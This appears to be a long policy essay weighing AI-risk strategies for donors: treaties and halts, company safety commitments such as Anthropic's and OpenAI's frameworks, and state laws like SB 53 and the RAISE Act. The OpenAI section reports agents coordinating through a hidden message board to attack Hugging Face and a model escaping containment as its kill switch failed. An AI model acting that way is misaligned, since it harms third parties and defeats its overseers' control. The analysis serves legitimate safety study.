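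It makes more sense to give each measure its own chance of success. Suppose a modest law has a 50 per cent chance of passing and would remove 1 percentage point of risk, while a treaty that halts development has a 2 per cent chance and would remove 40 points. If a campaign shifts the log-odds of either by the same amount, its effect is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 for the law and 0.02 × 0.98 × 40 = 0.78 for the treaty. Campaigning for the treaty would then reduce risk about three times as much. If the treaty would remove only 10 points, campaigning for the law would be slightly better. A low chance of success is therefore not enough to rule a measure out, although the calculation overstates the value of campaigning for the treaty if only a disaster could bring it about.

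Preparation ranks higher if governments could suddenly become willing to act. If an accident makes them willing to act within weeks, they will use whatever plans and tools already exist. Scher and colleagues want a draft treaty ready for that moment. IFP fears that without preparation, politicians under pressure will adopt something crude, such as a ban on new data centres.

### How far ahead the United States is

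A country can safely slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause, while the AI Futures Project expects it to take about a year. On either estimate, domestic rules alone would not provide the full two years at the top of Amodei's one-to-two-year range unless the US lead grew.

Chip controls and better security then complement domestic rules, because each extra month of lead allows another month of caution. They are less useful if safety needs ten years. Extending a six-month lead by three months would still leave a gap of more than nine years, which only an agreement with China could close. Chips would also matter to such an agreement, because inspectors would count and monitor them to check that neither side was cheating.

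A long US lead also gives China more reason to sign a deal, since an enforced tie is better than losing, and the United States less reason. IFP wants to extend the lead partly for the bargaining power. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

The US lead in the abilities of the best models may also be too simple a measure of how quickly China could respond if the United States slowed down. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, because of constraints on their industry and the government's priorities.

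### Interventions that could backfire

An agreement to slow down could leave the world worse off if it collapses. If it lowers the risk by a points while it holds and raises it by b points if it fails, it is worth signing as long as the chance of failure is below

a / (a + b).

Suppose an optimist thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a treaty, 5 per cent with a successful one and 20 per cent after one collapses. The optimist should sign only if the chance of collapse is below a third. A pessimist whose three figures are 75, 10 and 90 per cent should sign even if the chance of collapse is 81 per cent. People who disagree about whether a fragile treaty is reckless may therefore disagree only about the risk without one.

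Arms control agreements have varied widely in how long they last. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

How bad a collapse would be is more speculative. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, described below, would let the world keep building chips. The researcher Tom Davidson worries that if the deal broke down, companies would have so much computing power that the race to superintelligence would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review of the plan, replies that the danger depends more on how well people understand alignment when the race restarts, and that they would have learned a good deal by then.

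Domestic rules can backfire as well. Winter and Bullock argue that restrictions in democracies might move research to authoritarian states, and that governments find it hard to undo rules. They cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of wasted effort, because personal computers made it obsolete almost at once. The main worry about technical research is that it helps companies build more capable AI. Someone who takes all these dangers seriously will favour measures that are easy to reverse, even if their expected benefits are smaller.

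### Halt, deal or lead

MIRI bases its strategy on the beliefs that alignment is very hard, time is short and no country's lead is long enough to matter. It says humanity needs an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, rates four possible futures by how dangerous each would be.

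| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then an international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgements of each future once it has come about. They leave out the chance of reaching that future, which is where a halt does worst, since the team itself calls a halt difficult to implement. To rank efforts to bring these futures about, a donor would have to include that chance.

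Scher and colleagues describe a halt in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and monitor smaller ones above 10²² operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored buildings. (The H100 is a leading AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Intelligence agencies would help find existing chips. The coalition would also ban research that advances general AI, which Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do. Companies could go on using today's models. The halt would end only after alignment research had succeeded for years and governments had dealt with other dangers such as misuse. Countries could adopt the plan in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. On this view, the best things to fund now are ways of tracking and checking chips,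 and efforts to persuade governments that the danger is real.

The AI Futures Project also wants an international agreement, but one that lets AI development continue. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario for "Plan A", which the project recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI would have automated AI research. They put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect, make AI research public and gradually raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they hold the limit at about the level of the best human experts and use these systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

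The paper predicts that an unchecked race would end in extinction or in permanent rule by a tiny group, so a technical solution would not be enough. If one company aligned a superintelligence in secret, its leaders could still take over the world. Publishing the research and letting dozens of companies catch up is meant to prevent this.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, gives three main reasons not to wait beyond 2040. The deal may collapse. Each country might hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, which could be enough to build a dangerous AI in somewhat over a decade. Training also needs fewer computers every year, so a few scattered ones would eventually be enough.

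As a rough calculation, if researchers have a 5 per cent chance of solving alignment each year, and the deal has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, the solution comes first only about half the time. If expert-level AI raises the researchers' chance to 20 per cent a year, that rises to about 80 per cent. Plan A is in effect a bet that AI can speed up alignment research this much without escaping control. MIRI considers that bet irresponsible. The AI Futures Project also takes pausing seriously and includes Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. The sympathetic reviewer thinks Plan S would need intrusive surveillance to work, and would be less stable than Plan A because people would give up more economic growth.

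Critics of Plan A mostly attack its politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly argues that the plan details how each side would watch the other but lacks procedures for joint decisions. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of further work published the day after the scenario, is very uncertain about the best strategy but points out that nobody has worked out a rival plan in comparable detail. Its co-author Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of the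 plan as a goal, but it doesn't give a donor an estimate of g.

Amodei, who is more hopeful about alignment and opposes a halt, sees the remaining problem as getting every company to be careful. On that view, political work and setting an example for other companies have the most leverage. Amodei calls setting an example a "race to the top". He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this a few times. He wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He supports three bills on chips to protect the US lead, according to Mowshowitz. He also wants talks with China, but his plan could go ahead without them. Its main weakness is that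 alignment may take longer than the lead lasts.

### Acting without a settled forecast

Other strategists try to avoid depending on any of these forecasts. Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments hold back from heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the expertise, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Their argument requires only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, deep uncertainty about what it will be like, an eventual need for some government oversight, and long lead times for building institutions. They concede that the preparations would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, and might be insufficient if serious dangers were already appearing.

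IFP proposes 23 measures in the same spirit. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Others would develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing, or strengthen defences against cyberattacks and epidemics. IFP wants each measure to cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, without putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. IFP would slow AI research only if automation crossed a preset threshold, and would then steer computing power towards customers and safety research.

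These measures are attractive partly because people who disagree about t and g can all support them, but a measure that helps in many futures can still reduce risk less on average than one that helps in only a few. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. A preparatory measure that removes 1 percentage point of risk in each removes 1 point on average. A more drastic measure that removes 15 points in one future and nothing in the other nine removes 1.5 points on average. Winter and Bullock also argue that, with so much at stake, a 5 per cent chance of doing some good would justify the cost of a measure many times over. That may justify a bigger budget, but nearly every measure would pass this test, so it doesn't help a donor choose between them.

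Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can't derive the probability from past cases, because nothing similar has happened before, or from theory, because no well-tested account explains how such a catastrophe would come about. They have to rely on their own judgement, and no one can check their skill at predicting an event that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate of the risk would justify, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

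Their criticism applies fully to t and g here, and to most of the estimates in earlier sections. But everyone still has to choose, and refusing to estimate the risk leads to the same decisions as assuming that it is low. A government that adopts only policies with other benefits will do well if the risk is small, but badly if only a costly measure would have prevented a catastrophe.

### Plans that depend on fewer conditions

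Dickens suggests another way to cope with uncertainty, by preferring plans that would still work if some of their assumptions were wrong. He criticises AI companies' plans because every step must succeed. He counted at least eight conditions that must hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work, and he thought that plan the best of them. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 per cent.

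Dickens would rather combine several actions that depend on different conditions, so that any one could be enough. If three independent efforts each had a 50 per cent chance of working, there would be an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one did. He considers MIRI's report on the four futures the broadest published plan because it covers how each future could end well, and he reads it as implying that the Off Switch depends on the fewest conditions.

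Dickens acknowledges that counting conditions is only a rough guide, because plans should be compared by the chance that all their conditions hold together. A plan with a single condition that is 5 per cent likely to hold is much worse than the chain of eight. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the plan. "Governments agree to halt" could be counted as one condition or as four: that the United States agrees, that China agrees, that inspectors can detect cheating and that the agreement lasts.

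Backups are also less independent than they look. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives so suddenly that all three efforts fail, and that each still has an even chance of success overall. The chance that at least one works is then about 76 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent if they were independent. Some plans even make others less likely to work. Export controls that hold China back may help a plan based on a US lead but make China less willing to sign a treaty.

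The best plan overall is not always the best use of the next dollar. If two independent efforts each have a 50 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe, a third is needed only if both fail, which happens a quarter of the time. Each percentage point added to the third effort's chance of success therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe by only a quarter of a point. If a plan instead requires eight steps to succeed, and seven are almost certain while the last has a 10 per cent chance, each point added to the last step reduces the risk by nearly a full point. A donor might therefore do more good by improving the weakest step of a plan that is likely to fail than by adding another backup to one that is likely to succeed.

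## Have AI companies' safety commitments had the effect claimed for them?

The usual argument for pressing AI companies to make safety commitments is that persuading one company can change the whole industry, if competitors copy its promise and lawmakers then make it compulsory. Only a few companies build frontier models, and any of them can make a promise within weeks, without waiting for a legislature. Amodei's "race to the top" is one version of this argument.

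The best-known commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, it recalled its hopes for the original. It hoped that staff would work on safeguards faster if these were required for training and launching models. It also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model reached a dangerous level of ability, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act. Hindsight may have coloured this account, but the White House expressed similar hopes in 2023, when it obtained commitments from 15 AI companies and called them "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

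Critics expected less of the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues warned that companies face no penalty for breaking such promises, and that measures requiring coordination are less likely to succeed if they are voluntary. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum by December 2025, argued that Anthropic had never explained how it would decide to stop scaling, and that fundraising and competition influenced its decisions more than its formal safeguards did. None of these supporters or critics gave a probability, so nobody can score them as forecasters, but later events have supported some of their claims more than others.

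### The White House and Seoul promises

Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on their promises to the White House (the original 15, plus Apple, which signed in 2024). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

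The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did best on commitments that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. The highest average for any commitment was 92 per cent, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies don't make models that produce either, and most of that half got the points automatically.

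The lowest average, 17 per cent, was for protecting model weights from theft. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero and nobody scored above two-thirds, so the average could not have exceeded 21 per cent.)

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it for security reasons. Secrecy is harder to justify for the practice of rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average score was 34 per cent, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

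The study can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it graded only companies that had signed and has no scores from before 2023. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, the commitments partly described what those companies were already doing.

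The same problem affects the promises that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The main promise was to have a framework for managing severe risks. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) published a report on its progress, which cited its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI had first published that framework in December 2023, five months before Seoul. The summit is more likely to have prompted Meta's framework, which appeared only in 2025, though Meta may have been following its competitors.

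Having a framework also doesn't guarantee quality. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on six areas of safety, including their frameworks. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Anthropic came first with a C+ and no company got an A in any area. Two of the three that failed, xAI and Mistral, had signed the commitments at Seoul. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the grading penalises developers who publish their weights, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

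Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The bans were voluntary limits, though not promises about catastrophe, and the reversals came as the companies began to seek defence partnerships.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model that crossed a threshold of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, needed the next level's safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

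The policy seems to have worked at the third level. To meet its requirements, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. The company says the policy pushed it to build stronger defences. This is its own judgement, and it would have had other reasons to stop its models from helping terrorists, but it does describe specific work that followed a specific requirement.

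On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
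- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. They could include protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was part of the reason it narrowed its pledge.

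Anthropic has replaced the promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders now learn more about the company's risks, but the company has more freedom to carry on. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions by July.

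Anthropic's reasons, competition and slow governments, are not foolish, but those are the conditions in which a promise to pause alone would have mattered. If competitors and governments had been willing to stop too, Anthropic would hardly have needed such a promise. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who rejects the idea that stopping alone is pointless. Irving thinks the situation in 2026 was so dangerous that no one should have been doing capabilities research at a frontier company, and that one company stopping would make it easier for the others to stop.

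Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some now regard all such commitments as worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly. It also did so before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody knows whether it would have paused on reaching them. But the critics who expected competition to override this promise were right.

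### OpenAI's promise comes due

OpenAI had made a similar promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI would set the standard for those safeguards itself, so it could end a halt as soon as it had done so.

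The first big failure of 2026 came from models below that level. In late June and July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents separately on a very difficult hacking test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact through a hidden message board, where they traded over 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days.

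OpenAI's framework didn't prevent this. The promise to halt did not apply, because OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, and its most capable model, Astra, was not involved. For models rated High, the framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but it is unclear whether a test counted as such use. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools, and Mowshowitz writes that the company discovered the message board only after the attack.

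Over the next two months, OpenAI slowed its own work several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | The break-in |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might be Critical |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The break-in and Astra |
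| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training of its most advanced models | A model had escaped from its restricted environment |
| 28 September | Delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Risk of unauthorised behaviour |

The July stoppage came before OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical, so the promise can't explain it. The restrictions of 7 August are the best evidence that the promise had an effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra research jobs were still on hold eleven days later. The company had also begun monitoring everything Astra did with tools, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing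 cost of the work covered.

OpenAI gave both the break-in and its promise as reasons for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks, so the promise's effect is harder to isolate. If the break-in alone would have had an 80 per cent chance of causing the pause (an invented figure), the promise deserves at most a fifth of the credit.

The promise did not lead to a long halt either. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. It released the model widely within days, with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". This was arguably consistent with the framework, which let the company resume once it had specified its safeguards, but a reader could have taken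 "halt further development" to mean a long stop.

The September pause followed another accident. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filter on its internet access, and the kill switch failed. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI seems to have been repairing a fault it had just discovered, and it might have done so even if it had made no safety commitment.

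The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra may owe more to existing rules. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". When a company's staff can hold back a product for failing a safety standard, the company is behaving as supporters of commitments hoped. But OpenAI didn't say whether the bar came from its published framework, and it announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had an obvious interest in appearing careful.

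On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", which is prudent given Westover's argument that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a dangerous model. The 2025 framework had already provided for reports on safeguards, but OpenAI extended the idea to every frontier training run only after two models or groups of models had got out of their test environments.

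Promises can also give outsiders something to hold a company to. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted each company's promise to stop, and asked them to keep it. He said senators would act if the companies didn't. Anthropic, however, had withdrawn its promise six months earlier. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter, thought OpenAI's precautions were good but saw no interest at the company in a long pause. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI says the new version will go further. But if a company can rewrite a promise in the month it takes effect, the promise does not bind it as a law would.

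### Copying, law and reputation

The best-supported part of the claimed mechanism is that companies copy each other's commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's. In footnotes to its 2025 version, OpenAI says that two of its standard reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. By 2025, OpenAI and Meta had even adopted the promise to stop.

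Anthropic's example was not the only influence on other companies. OpenAI announced its framework in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, so pressure from governments may have led several companies to write frameworks at about the same time. If so, Anthropic's example sped up the other frameworks by less than the order of dates suggests. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI was still applying its own rule on Critical models in August, after Anthropic had dropped its promise, so one company's retreat did not immediately set off a race to the bottom.

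The claim that the commitments were adopted into law is also well supported. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, agrees with Anthropic that company frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The laws now influence companies too. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI 2026). But by Anthropic's own description, these laws took only the duty to write and publish a framework from the policies. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Legislators might also have required frameworks even if no company had written one, though they would have had less to work from.

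Without a law, the main thing that could make a company keep a promise under pressure is the harm it would suffer from breaking it. Some staff do object. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Far more employees have stayed and asked the government for help. By the end of July, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter warns about competition, so its signatories evidently don't expect their employers' promises to be enough.

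The largest public attack on a company's safety reputation came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which CAIS organised, says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement's supporters ranged from the president of MIRI to Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI built as fast as possible. CAIS's three main charges were that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise, that it promotes self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, which is unfair at least in the case of the withdrawn promise, since the company explained that change in a long public post.

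*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, but that the share sale raised a record sum of over $81 billion. The sale reveals little about the statement's effect, because the statement came too late for most investors to act on. It reveals more about the effect of Anthropic's withdrawing its promise to pause, which investors had known about for nine months and which evidently did not put them off. The statement may even discourage companies from making such promises. Its organisers singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company, and a competitor that had never promised to pause could not be accused of breaking its word.

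Commitments are therefore weakest at getting companies to hold back under pressure. They have helped produce safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers and the extra security around Astra, when a company could add them and keep developing its models. The longer stoppages mostly followed accidents, and Anthropic's six-week delay came after it had given up its promise to pause. A donor who funds a campaign for commitments can hope for better safeguards and for frameworks that lawmakers may later adopt, but should expect little from a promise to stop while competitors continue.

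The wording campaigns ask for also matters. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its exact goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. OpenAI's promise to halt described in some detail what would trigger a halt, but let the company decide what would be enough to end it.

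## Have AI laws, and campaigns for them, had the effect claimed for them?

Companies can drop a promise when it becomes expensive, but they can't repeal a law. This is the main argument for spending money on legislation instead of on campaigns for commitments. A campaign for a law lowers the risk of catastrophe only indirectly, though, and its leverage is the product of three factors:

- how much the campaign raises the chance that the law passes;
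- how far the law moves companies from what they would have done anyway to what it requires;
- how much risk the full change in behaviour would remove.

In the earlier example, a $10 million campaign raised the chance of a law by 2 percentage points. The example in effect assumed that without the law, companies would do none of what it requires, and that full compliance would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. The table makes these invented assumptions less favourable one at a time, and the changes are cumulative.

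| Assumption | Microdooms averted per $1 million |
|---|---|
| As above | 20 |
| Companies would have done 80% of it anyway | 4 |
| Full compliance removes 0.25 points of risk, not 1 | 1 |
| The campaign adds 0.5 points to the chance of passing, not 2 | 0.25 |

NunoSempere's median estimate implies about half a microdoom for the next $1 million of technical research. By that estimate, the campaign is forty times as good as research before the changes and half as good after them, although none of the changes is extreme.

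### From a veto to three state laws

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have required frontier AI companies to assess whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a kill switch. Lawfare adds that the bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Eight of California's members of Congress objected that the dangers were "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

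Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and a year after the veto he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It dropped the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and kill switches. Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but the final version leaves this to the legislature, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum.

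State assemblyman Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois has since followed with its own law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

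AI safety bills pass more often than their opponents' resources might suggest. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in 2025, of which only a dozen were about AI safety. At least two of the safety bills became law, or about one in six. But the count doesn't show how much a campaign changed those odds, which is what a donor needs to know. Legislators, experts, advocacy groups and companies all shaped SB 53, for example, and Newsom might have signed a similar bill without any one of them.

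A defeat may only postpone a law. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. If so, the 2024 campaign was not necessarily worthless, even though it failed. Winning would have been worth less than the full value of SB 1047, because California would have had a weaker law by 2026 anyway. The gain would have been two years, plus the value of the audits and other lost provisions.

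Those provisions matter because companies keep lobbying after it is clear that some law will pass. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California had narrowed its requirement to report hacks to those causing physical harm, while New York's bill also covered potential harm. A donor who checks only whether a law passes will miss this kind of weakening.

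### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress can also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump used an executive order to direct federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. But as of September 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local.

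Both sides of the dispute say they want federal rules, but they disagree about whether these should replace stronger state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that Congress would make SB 53 the national standard. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom himself saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

Pre-emption can make a weak state law better or worse than it looks. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Congress soon overrides the law and puts nothing in its place, the law loses about 30 per cent of its expected value. If Congress instead copies the law as a minimum that states may exceed, as Amodei wants, a campaign in one state will have helped protect the whole country. But if Congress copies it as a maximum, the campaign may have helped block better laws.

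### What would a donation to a candidate achieve?

Donors can also try to change who writes the laws. In October 2025, on the day Bores announced that he was running for Congress, Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published an unusually explicit estimate of what a donation would do. Bores was running in a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so only the primary mattered. Neyman gave him a 20 per cent chance of winning it and worked out the price of raising that chance as follows:

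1. Bores has a 1.6 per cent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. An extra vote costs about $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes cost $300,000, and one percentage point of winning chance costs about $190,000.
3. Money given on the first day is worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a large opening total attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. This cuts the price to about $75,000 a point.
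4. Donations may provoke more spending by the other side, which raises the price to about $85,000.

Neyman then estimated how much a victory would reduce existential risk. He thought that the risk would differ by 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government's decisions on AI were generally wise or unwise. Congress accounts for perhaps a tenth of this, and Bores might make Congress 2 per cent better. Neyman doubled the result because Bores might do as much good in other ways, such as by later joining the cabinet:

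0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002.

This is 200 microdooms, so each extra percentage point in the chance of winning averts two. At $85,000 a point, $1 million averts about 24 microdooms, six times NunoSempere's median for the average $1 million of research. A commenter on Neyman's post calculated a cost of $4 million to $5 million per basis point, and praised the estimate because public calculations this thorough are rare. In December Neyman still rated donations to Bores about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities.

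However, the law lets one person give a candidate only $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. Giving that amount on the first day averts about 0.16 microdooms. Someone with $1 million would have to give most of it to a super PAC, an independent political group that can't coordinate its spending with the campaign. Neyman guessed that super PAC money was perhaps a quarter as effective as early donations. The $1 million would then avert about six microdooms, not much more than the average for research.

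The estimate of Bores's chances of winning is better supported than the estimate of what he would achieve. Campaigns have long experience of winning votes through advertising, although Neyman admits that he has no good source for the cost per vote, and puts the cost of a point at $40,000 to $170,000 with only 50 per cent confidence. No comparable experience supports the claim that one member could make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. If the true figure were 0.2 per cent, first-day donations would avert 2.4 microdooms per $1 million. The calculation also doesn't specify which laws Bores would help to pass or what companies would do differently, so it would be hard to tell from later events where it went wrong.

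### The campaign and its result

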